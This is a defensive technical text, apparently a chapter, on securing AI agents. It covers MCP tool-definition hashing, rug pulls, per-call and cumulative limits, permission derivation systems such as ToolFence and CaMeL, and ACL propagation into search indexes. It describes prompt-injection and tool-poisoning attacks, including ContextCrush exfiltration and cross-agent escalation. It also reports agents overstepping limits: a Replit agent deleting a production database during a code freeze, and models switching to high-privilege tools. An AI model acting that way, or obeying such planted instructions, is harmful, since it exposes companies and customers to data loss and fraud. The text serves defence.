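### One changed sentence

A hash function turns text of any length into a short, fixed-length code. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and with a modern function such as SHA-256, there is no known practical way to write a second text with the same code as the first. Here is the approved record for `track_parcel`, with a made-up hash.

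```
name:          track_parcel
description:   Returns the delivery status of a parcel.
input schema:  parcel_number (text): "Number on the shipping label"
hash:          7c1e...a94b
```

A month later, the delivery company's server returns this definition.

```
name:          track_parcel
description:   Returns the delivery status of a parcel.
               Use this tool before every refund.
input schema:  parcel_number (text): "Number on the shipping label"
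hash:          e205...31f8
```

Before computing the hash, the gateway puts the fields in a standard order and removes irrelevant spacing, so that harmless layout changes don't trigger an alert. The new hash doesn't match `7c1e...a94b`, so the gateway alerts the owner and leaves the tool out of the list it gives the agent, which keeps the new sentence from reaching the model.

The mismatch doesn't prove an attack. The delivery company may want agents to check whether a parcel is lost before they refund it, or it may want to learn which orders the retailer refunds. The owner has to find out which, and customers can't track parcels through the agent until she approves the new version. The retailer could avoid this interruption by having the gateway always give the model the stored, approved definition instead of the one the server returns. Calls would then fail only if the delivery company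 had also changed the arguments its tool accepts.

The hash has to cover everything in the definition that the model may read. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes attacks that put instructions in the descriptions of individual arguments. If the retailer hashed only the main description, an instruction in the description of `parcel_number` would pass the check. MCP definitions can also have annotations, which are hints such as whether a tool only reads data. Attacks through annotations succeeded in 24.3% of Shaikh and Montaruli's trials.

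The gateway should also check the definition the agent is about to load, because MCP lets a server return different tools to different callers. A server could pass a nightly check by returning a clean definition to the test account, then return a hostile one to the support agent.

### What a matching hash misses

The delivery company can rewrite the program behind `track_parcel` without changing the tool's definition, so the hash would still match. The new program might copy every parcel number to a third party, or return a delivery status containing instructions for the agent. *MCP-38* (2026) includes such a rewrite among the ways a trusted server can become hostile, along with a malicious update to software the server depends on.

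Hashing the package closes much of this gap for software that the retailer installs, but many companies leave it open. Noma found that MCP servers set to use the "latest" version download new releases each time an agent loads them. Even a pinned server can fetch unpinned components, and Kraishan's scanner found loosely specified dependencies in about 3% of the servers it examined.

Nobody outside the delivery company can hash the program on its server, but the retailer can test what the tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) proposes sending a tool fixed test calls and comparing the replies with earlier ones. Over 77 days, the replies of seven tools on 16 servers drifted, although no server's reported version number changed. In a simulated rug pull, a gate based on these tests cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

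A changed reply isn't necessarily suspicious. One of the seven tools reported current conditions, which are supposed to change, and the correct answers from `track_parcel` change as parcels move. The retailer could test `track_parcel` with a parcel that arrived last year, but a hostile server could recognise the test and answer it correctly.

MCP-38 also warns of gradual drift, in which each change is too small to worry anyone. Reviewers should therefore compare a new definition with both the previous version and the last fully reviewed one.

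The rules on individual calls still apply when a hostile definition or reply gets through. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) proposes narrowing those rules to the user's current request. A separate model receives only the request and trusted copies of the tool schemas, and lists the calls the request justifies. Fixed rules then check each call and its arguments against that list. A hostile description can't add a permission because the separate model doesn't receive it.

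ToolFence had lower attack success on MCPTox than the defences Li and colleagues compared it with. On AgentDojo, a test of attacks through tool results, the attack success rate with the model Qwen3-max fell from 21.2% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by two percentage points. The design still needs a registry or something similar, because somebody has to supply the trusted schemas.

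### Signatures

A hash shows that a tool definition matches an approved copy, but an intruder who can edit the registry could replace both the definition and its hash. If the registry's records are signed with a key stored elsewhere, the gateway will reject the intruder's version.

The delivery company could also sign its own definitions. This would stop an impostor, or an intruder who controls the web server but not the signing key. The retailer still needs its own approval step, because if the delivery company turned hostile, it would sign the hostile version too.

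MCP has no standard way to pin or sign definitions, though researchers have proposed several. SMCP, by Hou and colleagues, adds a "Trusted Component Registry" that gives agents, tools and servers verifiable identities. Both ends of a connection authenticate themselves, and the protocol carries identity and delegation information from one call to the next. Hou and colleagues give worked examples and list the threats each part addresses, but they don't measure how well the design works. Another proposal, ETDI, builds on OAuth to protect against altered and imitation tools. Either would have to be widely adopted to help with outside servers, but the retailer can sign its own registry records now.

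### Public registries and abandoned servers

Developers often find outside tools through public registries. The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025 and lets anyone publish a server. Kraishan collected the entire registry in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records. None of the records contained a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. A company therefore can't use the registry to look up last month's definition of `track_parcel` or get an approved hash.

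Even the information the registry does store changes often. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed in meaning or destination while every identifier stayed the same. Most of these changes were probably harmless edits, such as a rewritten summary. The 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of those moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an agent can tell a migration from a takeover. He recommends that registries store versions of tool definitions and that users consent again when a server changes host.

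Kraishan's scanner found no obvious tool poisoning on any of the 14,353 servers. This is the best evidence that the attack is rare on public servers, but it is weaker than it looks. The scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories and could miss disguised instructions. It also examined published code, and a live server may return something different.

Attackers can also get in through abandoned servers. In September 2026, the security company Ox Security published a scan of 15,465 MCP servers from three public registries, which used 5,095 different hostnames. Infosecurity Magazine reports that over 2% of the hostnames no longer resolved to any machine, and that some were available to buy. A buyer could put a hostile server at an address that agents still use, much as an attacker could have bought the expired domain in ForcedLeak. Ox sells products for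 such problems, but a company can easily check the hostnames on its own list.

Ox also found that nearly 16% of the hostnames resolved outside the United States, in countries including Russia and China. This matters if the retailer has promised to keep customer data in a particular region, because MCP has no way to express such a rule. A foreign location alone doesn't make a server unsafe.

### Catalogues and enforced lists

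A company's tool registry can be a catalogue that helps people find tools, or a list that a gateway enforces. With only a catalogue, a developer can still connect an agent to a server that nobody has reviewed. AWS warns against using a static document as a registry, because agents keep using unreviewed tools.

AWS Agent Registry is mainly a catalogue. AWS (2026) announced its general release on 31 August, with approval workflows, an audit trail and sharing across a company's accounts. It can also detect agents and gateways already running on AgentCore and add them automatically. AWS describes it as a "discovery service", in which a publisher submits a record and a curator approves it before others can find it. *Govern and Discover AI Agents and Tools with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Registry*, by the consultancy Xebia, also distinguishes the registry from the gateway, which carries the traffic.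 Deprecating a record therefore presumably doesn't disconnect an agent that already has the server's address, so the retailer would also have to remove the server from the gateway.

The registry checks that MCP and agent records follow the protocol's format. A poisoned description can pass this check, so the curator or a scanner that the company adds to the approval process must catch it. AWS's *Comprehensive registry migration guide* describes a setting, `APPROVE_ALL`, that skips human approval.

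AWS can refresh a record automatically from the server's web address, which keeps it accurate but could also copy a hostile change into the catalogue. InfoQ reported that during the preview, any update to a record returned it to draft and required new approval. The retailer should test whether this also applies to automatic refreshes in the released version.

Google's gateway checks Agent Registry on each outgoing call. Google Cloud says each gateway can govern up to 5,000 registered resources, a limit that a large company might exceed. The check confirms that the destination is registered, but it doesn't compare the tool's current description with the approved one.

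Microsoft is bringing its agent registries together under Agent 365, which gives a company one place to find its agents. A company using Foundry also needs to record which tool definitions its agents load and whether those definitions have changed, because an inventory of agents doesn't show this.

| Registry | What it lists | What it checks | Effect on tool calls | Release stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
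| AWS Agent Registry | Agents, tools, MCP servers, skills | Format of MCP and agent records, plus human approval unless switched off | None directly, because the gateway applies its own rules | General release, August 2026 |
| Google Agent Registry | Agents, tools, MCP servers, other endpoints | Whether a destination is on the list | The gateway refuses unlisted destinations unless a policy permits the address | Google's gateway overview gives none |
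| Microsoft Agent 365 | Agents | Agent identity, through Entra Agent ID | Entra limits which systems an agent can reach | Entra Agent ID in general release, registries still merging |
| Official MCP Registry | Public MCP servers | No tool definitions | None | Opened as a preview, September 2025 |

On any of these platforms, a company that wants to block altered definitions should confirm which component compares the hashes, and may have to build one itself.

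### Skills

A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. A retailer might write one on handling damaged goods, with the questions to ask and the order in which to use the tools. The model doesn't call a skill as it would a tool, so a gateway has no arguments to check. Help Net Security explains that a company can see when a skill loads but can't reliably trace a later action to a particular line in it.

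A skill's text can steer tool calls just as a hostile tool description can, and it may be much longer. Noma found that most widely used skills had at least one risky characteristic. Reviewers also find skills harder to judge than code, because a sentence's effect depends on the rest of the conversation.

Skills are easier to pin than tools, however. They are usually static files that somebody has to update by hand, so they don't change silently as a remote server can. A hash of the file covers all of a skill's instructions, unless the file directs the agent to a web page or another file that can change separately. AWS Agent Registry accepts skills but doesn't refresh them automatically, so a person has to provide each new version.

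The retailer should limit who can edit the damaged-goods skill, have someone other than the editor approve each version, and test the agent with the new text before releasing it to customers. Even if the skill contains an instruction to refund £300 for every cracked kettle, the gateway still applies its £100 limit to each `process_refund` call.

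## What per-tool limits prevent and what they let through

The £100 limit caps the size of each refund, but not the number the agent can make. To know how much protection its limits give, the retailer has to work out which calls they still permit and what an attacker could do by combining them.

### Calculating the blast radius

For a principal p, the blast radius is the set of calls that policy permits:

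B(p) = { (t, a, r) : p may call tool t with arguments a on resource r }

"Policy" here means every check on a call, both at the gateway and in the system behind the tool. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) similarly defines an agent's "effective authority" to include whatever the agent can do through any credential or tool server within its reach. In its example, a user asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. Two read-only tools are enough for this, but with a common type of access token the assistant can call roughly 40, including 16 that make changes, and it can do so in any repository open to the user.

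The retailer can do the same calculation. Suppose its search index holds 50,000 passages, it has 150,000 customers and 400,000 orders, and the order server still offers the `delete_customer` tool. A refund can be any whole number of pence up to £100, so each order has 10,000 possible refund amounts. These numbers are illustrative. Each column of the table adds one restriction to the column before it.

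| Permitted calls (illustrative) | Valid agent credential and £100 limit only | `delete_customer` removed | Email only to the current customer | Orders only of the current customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages the agent can retrieve | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Orders it can read | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 3 |
| Refunds it can request (order and amount) | 4 billion | 4 billion | 4 billion | 30,000 |
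| Addresses it can email | Any | Any | 1 | 1 |
| Customers it can delete | 150,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one refund per order, the most an attacker could pay out falls from £40 million to £300. The first row stays the same because none of these restrictions affects the document search. The email row counts only addresses because the number of possible messages has no useful limit.

The number of permitted calls is a poor measure of harm. Removing `delete_customer` cuts permitted calls by less than 0.004%, yet it may be the most valuable change in the table. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weighting operations, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or permissions. They acknowledge that such weights measure neither the likely loss nor the chance of an attack. The retailer would probably learn more by reading the rows separately than by adding them up.

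### When the model picks the broader tool

Removing a broad tool helps even when a narrower one does the same job, because many models pick the broad one with no attacker involved. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The researchers made calls to the low-privilege tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and gave the agent up to five turns.

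Six of the 11 models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of the scenarios while a low-privilege one was still untried. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made models more likely to use high-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 chose one first in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 more after trying two. At the retailer, a brief database fault could make an agent switch from `get_order` to a tool that runs free-form queries.

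Real tools are rarely perfect substitutes for one another, so switching to a broader one is sometimes reasonable. General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. It cut one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training that targeted these choices worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27% with little effect on its general abilities.

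An easier measure is to label each tool with its privilege level so the model can see it. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this on the same 544 scenarios with eight models. The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to high-privilege tools until the low-privilege ones had failed. Adding an instruction to prefer low privilege helped further, but even the best configuration completed only 51.1% of scenarios without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%. A company that can remove the broad tool from the list, as in Uppala's experiment, doesn't have to rely on the model's preference.

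### Forty refunds under the limit

One of AWS's example rules permits refunds under $500. Forty refunds of $499 each satisfy the rule, and together they come to $19,960.

A stateless rule decides each call from the contents of that call alone. The fortieth request for $499 looks just like the first, so the rule has to give it the same answer. More generally, a stateless policy permits every sequence of calls

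b₁, b₂, …, bₙ

as long as each one belongs to B(p). Shrinking the blast radius reduces the choice of calls, but places no limit on n.

A counter adds the missing information. Before each refund of amount x, the software looks up the total already paid and allows the refund only if

total + x ≤ L

where L is the limit for some period. The retailer has to decide whose refunds go into the total. If it counts per conversation, an attacker can start another conversation. Counting per customer stops that, but not a group of fraudsters with forty accounts. A total for the whole agent catches the group as well, but it has to be high enough for a busy day. Suppose that honest refunds reach £6,000 on the busiest days and the retailer sets L at £8,000. On a quiet day with £2,000 of honest refunds, an attacker could take another £6,000 without reaching the limit. An attacker who does reach it causes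 a different problem, because honest customers then can't get refunds until the next day. The sensible arrangement is to use several counters and to alert staff well before the largest one runs out.

The refund service is the natural place to keep refund totals that span conversations, because it handles every payment and already checks whether an item has been refunded. A rule written in Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar, could take account of earlier refunds in a session, but not those in the customer's other sessions.

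A simple counter can also let refunds exceed the limit when two arrive at the same moment, because it may check both against the old total before adding either. ToolFence, the 2026 system that checks calls against a list derived from the user's request, avoids this by reserving part of the allowance before it sends a call. It makes the reservation permanent if the call succeeds and releases it if the call definitely failed. If the outcome is unknown, ToolFence keeps the reservation until somebody establishes what happened.

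Banks have long capped daily withdrawals as well as single ones. Such cumulative limits are less settled for agents, whose calls may spread over many tools and sub-agents. Surapani and colleagues name limits on aggregation and enforcement at the moment of the call as the two main gaps they found in the research.

### A permitted read, then a permitted email

A dishonest customer could get the retailer's agent to search for internal notes on fraud checks and email her a summary. Per-tool limits would permit both calls, because the agent is allowed to search the index and to email the customer in the conversation.

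A similar sequence has worked against a real coding tool, the editor Cursor, in an attack called ContextCrush. According to Help Net Security's summary of Noma's white paper, a developer asked for coding help, and the agent fetched documentation from a library that an attacker had poisoned. The agent then read local files and copied their contents into a GitHub issue that the attacker controlled, while the developer saw what looked like ordinary assistance.

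Data can also reach the wrong place by accident. *MCPHunt* (2026) plants recognisable markers in data and checks where they turn up, to measure how agents carry data between tool servers when nobody is attacking them. Specific prompt instructions reduced the rate of forbidden transfers to as little as 0.3%, a relative fall of 98%, but generic reminders helped only modestly and results varied by model.

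A stateless rule can't stop the retailer's leak because the email request contains the recipient and the text but no record of where the text came from. A filter might recognise an exact copy of an internal note but could easily miss a summary. The orchestrator has that record because it passed the note to the model one step earlier. It can label the conversation so that the gateway refuses further email, as it could after the model reads a supplier's manual. *MCPHunt* reports a small trial of such a guard with one model, which found fewer forbidden transfers with the guard on and no clear loss of completed tasks.

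The label has to outlast the permission. Taking away the agent's access to the notes doesn't remove what the model has already read from its input. In Parkinson and colleagues' proposal for "elastic" privilege, a session therefore keeps the label of every permission it has ever held, and sub-agents inherit the labels. One of their rules comes from Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", and forbids a session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change things or send data out. As a session approaches a forbidden combination, further permissions become more expensive. The multiplier is

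s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the combination that the session already has. With one of the three properties the multiplier is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the system refuses the third at any price. The agent pays from a limited budget that refills over time. The researchers present this as a design to test, and they list attacks that it would have to survive, including draining the budget on purpose.

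Applied strictly, the Rule of Two would stop the retailer's support agent from handling refunds, because each refund requires it to read a stranger's complaint, open her order and pay her. A label on the whole conversation is too coarse for this job, because the retailer needs to know where each piece of data is going.

### The wrong recipient

Suppose an employee asks her assistant to send a corrected price list to one of the retailer's 900 suppliers. An old email in the search results contains planted text that makes the model use a different supplier's address. The tool is the one she wanted and the address is on the approved list, so a rule that checks both will let the prices go to the intended supplier's rival.

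The mistake takes only one call, so a stateless rule could catch it if the rule had a trusted value to check the call against. The refund policy uses the customer number in the signed token this way. Here, the supplier the employee meant is given only in her request, not in any token.

Li et al.'s ToolFence paper calls an attack "within-tool" when the attacker keeps the same tool but changes an argument. In the paper's AgentDojo tests, a defence that filtered the list of tools greatly reduced attacks that needed a different tool, but it was noticeably weaker against within-tool attacks.

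### Permissions derived from the request

Several research systems use the user's request to narrow what the agent may do. Progent (2025) starts with a policy for the agent, narrows it automatically as a task proceeds, and widens it only with approval.

Zhu and Wang turn each request into a short-lived "intent certificate" that lists the kinds of action the request justifies, the records it covers and the largest permitted effect. If a customer asks only where her parcel is, the certificate doesn't include refunds, so the gateway hides `process_refund` for that request. The gateway also checks the contents of each call. In one example, a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, and the system rejects a call that would enter 2350. A request to find duplicate records and delete one gets two certificates, and the system issues the deletion certificate only after the user has picked a record.

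Because a model may write the certificate and may misread the user's request, Zhu and Wang separate two guarantees. The first is that even a badly written certificate can never permit a call that the company's fixed rules forbid, because every call must pass both the certificate and the rules. The second, that the certificate matches what the user asked for, is an assumption the software can't prove.

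An employee's request is a reasonable guide to what her assistant should do, but a retailer's customer may be the attacker, and she can clearly ask for something she shouldn't get, such as "refund all my orders twice". Permissions derived from her request help protect against text planted by third parties. The retailer still depends on its fixed rules and counters to protect against the customer herself.

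Zhu and Wang first ran 176 synthetic tasks with no language model. With certificates written by the researchers, the share of attack and mismatch tasks in which the system exposed an unjustified high-risk tool or accepted an unjustified call fell from 100% to zero. A task counted towards this share even if the system only showed such a tool, and no unsafe action ran to completion even without certificates. The system finished 43.1% of honest tasks in both set-ups, and most of the rest ended as drafts for a person to review. With certificates, it answered 13.7% of honest tasks with a question instead, and median processing time rose by about 42%.

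They then ran 306 trials with real models writing the certificates and choosing the tools. Again, no unsafe action ran to completion, but the system accepted an unjustified draft in 9% to 27% of the attack and mismatch tasks, depending on the model. A draft does no harm until somebody approves it, so the protection in those cases came from the reviewer. Stricter rules removed the unjustified drafts but substantially reduced the amount of work completed. The researchers had written those rules after studying the same failures, and they also wrote all the tasks.

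### Tying arguments to their source

ToolFence controls arguments in more detail. For each call that a request justifies, it records where every sensitive value must come from and how many times the agent may make the call. The record for the cracked kettle might look like this.

```
tool:          process_refund
order_number:  exactly as in the customer's request
amount_pence:  from the price field returned by get_order
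reason:        free
uses:          1
```

When the model requests a refund, software checks the values in the request against the record. It rejects an amount taken from a supplier's manual, because `get_order` never returned that amount. It also rejects a second refund, because the agent has used up its allowance. The choice of permitted sources matters, because `get_order` also returns delivery instructions. If the record allowed a value to come from those instructions, anyone who placed an order could choose that value.

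The first list of permitted calls sometimes omits a step the task needs. A separate model then reviews the missing permission, and if it approves, the agent must repeat the call and pass the same checks. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, removing this review cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defence. Removing the checks on arguments instead hardly changed completion but raised attack success from 5.1% to 24%.

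Li and colleagues also replayed 512 proposed calls, 285 of them unauthorised, against permissions of increasing detail. A permission that named only the tool let through 89% of the unauthorised calls. Adding the source of each value reduced this to 81%, adding the stage of the task to 41%, and adding the number of uses to 1.8%. All the legitimate calls passed every time. The sizes of these reductions are a poor guide to real attacks, because the researchers deliberately included repeated calls and calls at the wrong stage. Still, the experiment shows that each check stops calls that the others miss.

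The five unauthorised calls that still got through all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of her "new landlord". The check on the number's source passed because the number came from the user. It would also pass false details from any other user who had been deceived outside the system.

### Following data through the agent

CaMeL (2025), ToolFence's best-known predecessor, attaches the restrictions to the data. One model reads only the user's request and writes a small program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads outside text and extracts values from it. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and the people who may read it. This information-flow control addresses the leak of internal notes, because a summary of a note would inherit the note's tag and `send_email` would fail for a customer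 who isn't among the note's permitted readers. An email containing only her refund amount could still go out, whereas the label on the whole conversation would have blocked it.

Li and colleagues compared both systems on AgentDojo, MCPTox, ASB and AgentLAB. The attacks in ASB come through tool results and the agent's memory, and those in AgentLAB are spread over many steps and records. The table gives the results with the model Qwen3-max.

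| Benchmark | Attack success: no defence | CaMeL | ToolFence | Tasks completed without attack: no defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 66.3% | 43.1% | 64.3% |
| ASB | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 45.3% | 67.2% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 40.1% | 61.1% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 44.4% | 65.4% |

ToolFence had the lowest attack success, or tied for it, in all 15 combinations of benchmark and model. The models also included Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma 3 27B. On 200 AgentDojo cases, an average run took 6.3 seconds with no defence, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL, which calls its models repeatedly to write and run code.

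Li and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves, using the same model for both of its roles, and its developers might have got better results. The attacks on AgentDojo followed six standard patterns, and an attacker had refined the AgentLAB attacks in advance and then left them unchanged. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they examined by studying each defence and designing an attack around it. Nobody in these tests did that to ToolFence, so the zeros on AgentDojo should be treated with caution.

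The most worrying result is on AgentLAB, whose attacks still succeeded against ToolFence 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama. An attacker who spreads false records through a long task can make a harmful action look like a required step, and the reviewing model may then approve it. ToolFence compares each call with its list of permissions, so later checks won't catch a mistake in the list.

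These systems are probably more than the retailer needs for refunds. Hand-written rules, a counter and a check in the refund service can easily cover four tools and a fixed procedure. The systems make more sense for an employee's assistant that can do hundreds of different jobs, because nobody could write rules for all of them in advance.

### More servers, more combinations

Each tool server that an agent connects to adds tools whose results can influence calls to all the agent's other tools. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) ran 847 attack scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. When an attacker controlled one server, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with only that server connected, 58.4% with two servers, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. The 78.3% figure is widely repeated.

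The upward trend is plausible, because a hostile server gains more tools to misuse. The exact figure is a poor guide to current agents because all three models date from 2024. Shaikh and Montaruli found in July 2026 that the newest models resisted published tool-poisoning attacks far better than older ones.

The same paper also measures how separating servers affects attack success and task completion. With no barrier between servers, 61.3% of cross-server attacks succeeded and agents completed 94.2% of their tasks. When the user had to approve each flow of data between servers, attack success fell to 31.7% and task completion to 87.4%. Blocking all such flows cut attack success to 8.7%, but task completion fell to 61.8%. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the 8.7% to their own extension to MCP, but by default the extension asks the user for approval, the setting in which 31.7% of attacks succeeded.

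According to Help Net Security, Noma found that a typical company has well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents, and that one in four tool servers exposes agents to the risk of running arbitrary code. A hundred tools form 9,900 ordered pairs, so nobody can review every "read this, then send that" by hand. It is more practical to label each tool once, according to whether it reads sensitive data, takes in outside text or sends data out, and to write rules about the labels. But if the registry wrongly lists even one tool as unable to send data out, the rules will permit a combination they were meant to prevent.

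One of Noma's examples involved no attacker. A Replit coding agent deleted a production database with records of more than 1,200 executives during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. A rule blocking deletions during a freeze would have needed to check only the date and the tool's name.

### Permissions that add up across agents

Splitting work between agents reduces each agent's blast radius, but one agent may be able to use another's permissions. Suppose the retailer's support agent can refund up to £100 and write case notes, and a finance agent reads those notes and can refund up to £500. Text planted in a complaint could pass through the support agent into a case note and influence the finance agent to make a larger refund, without either agent making a call that its rules forbid. A review of the support agent's permissions alone would miss this risk because it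 would find only the £100 limit.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes drawing a graph of such influence. One agent points to another if it can write something that the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages, and if the potential effect is large enough. To measure the effect, Parisel uses the distance between the resources involved in the company's structure:

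d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 for how sensitive the resources are. Case notes in customer service and payment records in finance have only the company in common, so D is 0, and with F at 1.5 the distance is 0.75. Two systems within the finance department have a D of 1 and a distance of about 0.19. If the company sets the threshold at 0.5, the graph includes the arrow from the support agent to the finance agent but leaves out arrows between agents that work only within finance.

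An agent's real exposure then includes the permissions of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. In this example, that is

B(support) ∪ B(finance)

where ∪ means "in either set", so the support agent's effective limit for a single refund is £500.

Parisel calls the distance d a "compositional blast radius", a different use of the term. It doesn't measure how harmful an action is, since reading a record and deleting it are at distance zero. The graph is deliberately cautious, so an arrow shows that one agent could influence a second, not that the second would obey. Parisel illustrates the method on a sample company but doesn't test whether it predicts real incidents.

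It is useful for finding missing checks. The retailer could stop the finance agent from reading free-text notes and have it accept only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. If the refund service kept its own checks, planted text could then at most trigger a refund that the customer's own order supports.

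## Keeping document permissions correct across many data sources

The retailer's limits on orders, refunds and email did not change the first row of the blast-radius table, because the agent could still retrieve any of the 50,000 passages in the search index. A gateway rule can do little to prevent this. It can cap the amount in a `process_refund` call, but a `search_documents` call contains only a query such as "kettle price", which doesn't show which documents will come back. Once the gateway allows the call, the index determines which documents the agent receives.

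Customers have no accounts in the retailer's file stores, so no ACL lists them. For the customer-facing agent, the retailer can simply build a separate index of only the documents customers may read, excluding the internal notes on fraud checks.

Permissions are harder to keep correct in an assistant for staff, because a buyer, a warehouse clerk and the finance director all use the same search tool but should get different documents. The source systems hold the access control lists (ACLs) that determine who can read each document. The search index holds copies of the documents, so it needs copies of their ACLs as well.

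### One contract on its way into the index

Suppose the buying team keeps a kettle supplier's contract in a SharePoint folder that only the Buying group can open.

A connector first crawls the folder, reading every file in turn. It must be able to read anything any employee might search for, so it usually runs under a very powerful account. To copy SharePoint permissions into Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service for developers, the connector needs permissions of its own rather than a user's. One of them, `Sites.FullControl.All`, covers every SharePoint site in the company, but an administrator can replace it with `Sites.Selected`, which covers only chosen sites. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) uses `Sites.Selected` in its design.

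A contract stored in SharePoint probably has no access control list (ACL) of its own, because files inherit permissions from the folder, library and site above them unless somebody has set an exception. The connector therefore works out the combined permissions for each file.

Next, software splits the contract into perhaps 30 passages, and each passage needs its own copy of the ACL. In a common Azure set-up, the index stores only passages, and the service ignores the settings that would copy an ACL for a whole file, so the developer has to map the ACL to the passages separately. If she forgets, the ACL fields stay empty and the buyers can't find their own contract. Microsoft warns that if she forgets to copy a sensitivity label, such as "confidential", the service doesn't filter the passages by label at all. People whom the label should exclude may then find them.

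If everything works, the index holds 30 records like this one.

```
text:        "From March, the unit price of the 1.7-litre kettle..."
source:      Buying/Contracts/kettle-supplier.docx
user_ids:    (none)
group_ids:   Buying
ACL copied:  00:00 today
```

When a buyer asks about kettle prices, the search service takes her identity from her login token and finds her groups. It then returns passages that list her or one of those groups as permitted readers.

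### Rules that change in translation

The Buying group may contain a smaller group, Kitchen Buyers, whose members would be denied access by a connector that copies only direct members. AWS's *Document-level access controls* states that Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base, AWS's ready-made RAG service, also resolves nested groups in SharePoint. The service uses the memberships from its last crawl, so a buyer who has just joined Kitchen Buyers can't find the contract until the next synchronisation.

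Microsoft's documentation is less clear about group changes. Microsoft says Azure AI Search fetches a user's groups when she searches, which should keep them current, but also lists group membership among the changes that appear only after a synchronisation. The retailer could check by removing a test user from a group and searching again.

Deny rules are also hard to represent in an index that stores only lists of permitted readers. To enforce "everyone in Buying except Tom", the connector would have to list all the other buyers by name and update the list whenever somebody joined. Amazon's service avoids this by copying denied users and groups too, and a denial overrides any permission. Azure AI Search returns a document if any one of its permission checks succeeds, so a role that covers a whole Azure Data Lake Storage container lets its holder retrieve every file in it, even if a file's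 own ACL is more restrictive.

ServiceNow, a system for help desks and staff services, lets administrators write scripts that decide who may read an article. According to Microsoft, the default set-up of the ServiceNow connector for Microsoft 365 Copilot doesn't evaluate these scripts, but an advanced option does. An older Microsoft guide, *Troubleshoot issues with the ServiceNow Knowledge Copilot connector*, describes the connector marking any article with a scripted deny rule as closed to everybody. That is safe, but search then can't find the article even for employees who can open it in ServiceNow.

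Data warehouses often have permissions on individual rows. Two regional managers can run the same query on the retailer's sales table and get different rows, because the warehouse adds each manager's region to the query as a filter. A document ACL applies to the whole document, so if a nightly job with full access writes the table into a report and a connector indexes it, each manager can see either all of the report or none of it. The retailer could produce a separate report for each region, or keep the table out of the index and have the assistant query the warehouse under the manager's own identity. Google Cloud asks administrators to make this choice for sources such as BigQuery, its warehouse. The live query is usually safer for a table with row-level permissions.

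User names also have to be matched across systems. In an example from Google Cloud's *Map external identities*, an employee is JaneDoe@example.com in the company directory but JDoe in one application, so an administrator has to supply the match. Amazon's service matches people by exact email address. According to AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement*, if the addresses differ, the user gets no results from that source. Reusing an address is more dangerous, because a new employee with a former employee's email could match that person's permissions.

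Very long ACLs can also lose entries. Azure AI Search supports 32 entries per file from Data Lake Storage and 1,000 from SharePoint, and Microsoft warns that the service might not enforce permissions beyond those limits. Google Cloud's *Configure identity provider* gives a limit of 3,000 readers per document, counting a group as one reader. Granting access to groups rather than individuals keeps most companies well below these limits.

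### When the ACL is missing

An administrator who limits a connector's permissions too tightly can accidentally expose restricted documents. ServiceNow keeps the access rules for HR articles in a separate area that requires an extra role to read. If the connector's account lacks that role, ServiceNow returns an empty list of rules instead of an error. Microsoft warns that the connector may then index the articles as open to everyone. Pay policies and disciplinary procedures could appear in any employee's search results.

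Documents can be exposed if a system treats missing permissions as a lack of restrictions. Amazon Quick, AWS's assistant for employees, takes a safer approach with files in Amazon S3 storage. Once an administrator has turned on access control lists (ACLs) for a collection, Quick won't index a file without an ACL entry, according to AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for ACL support for S3* (2026). Copilot connectors require at least one entry for each item, but Microsoft's *Understand access controls and data security* shows that the entry can be "Everyone". A developer who can't work out the real permissions can meet the requirement by choosing "Everyone".

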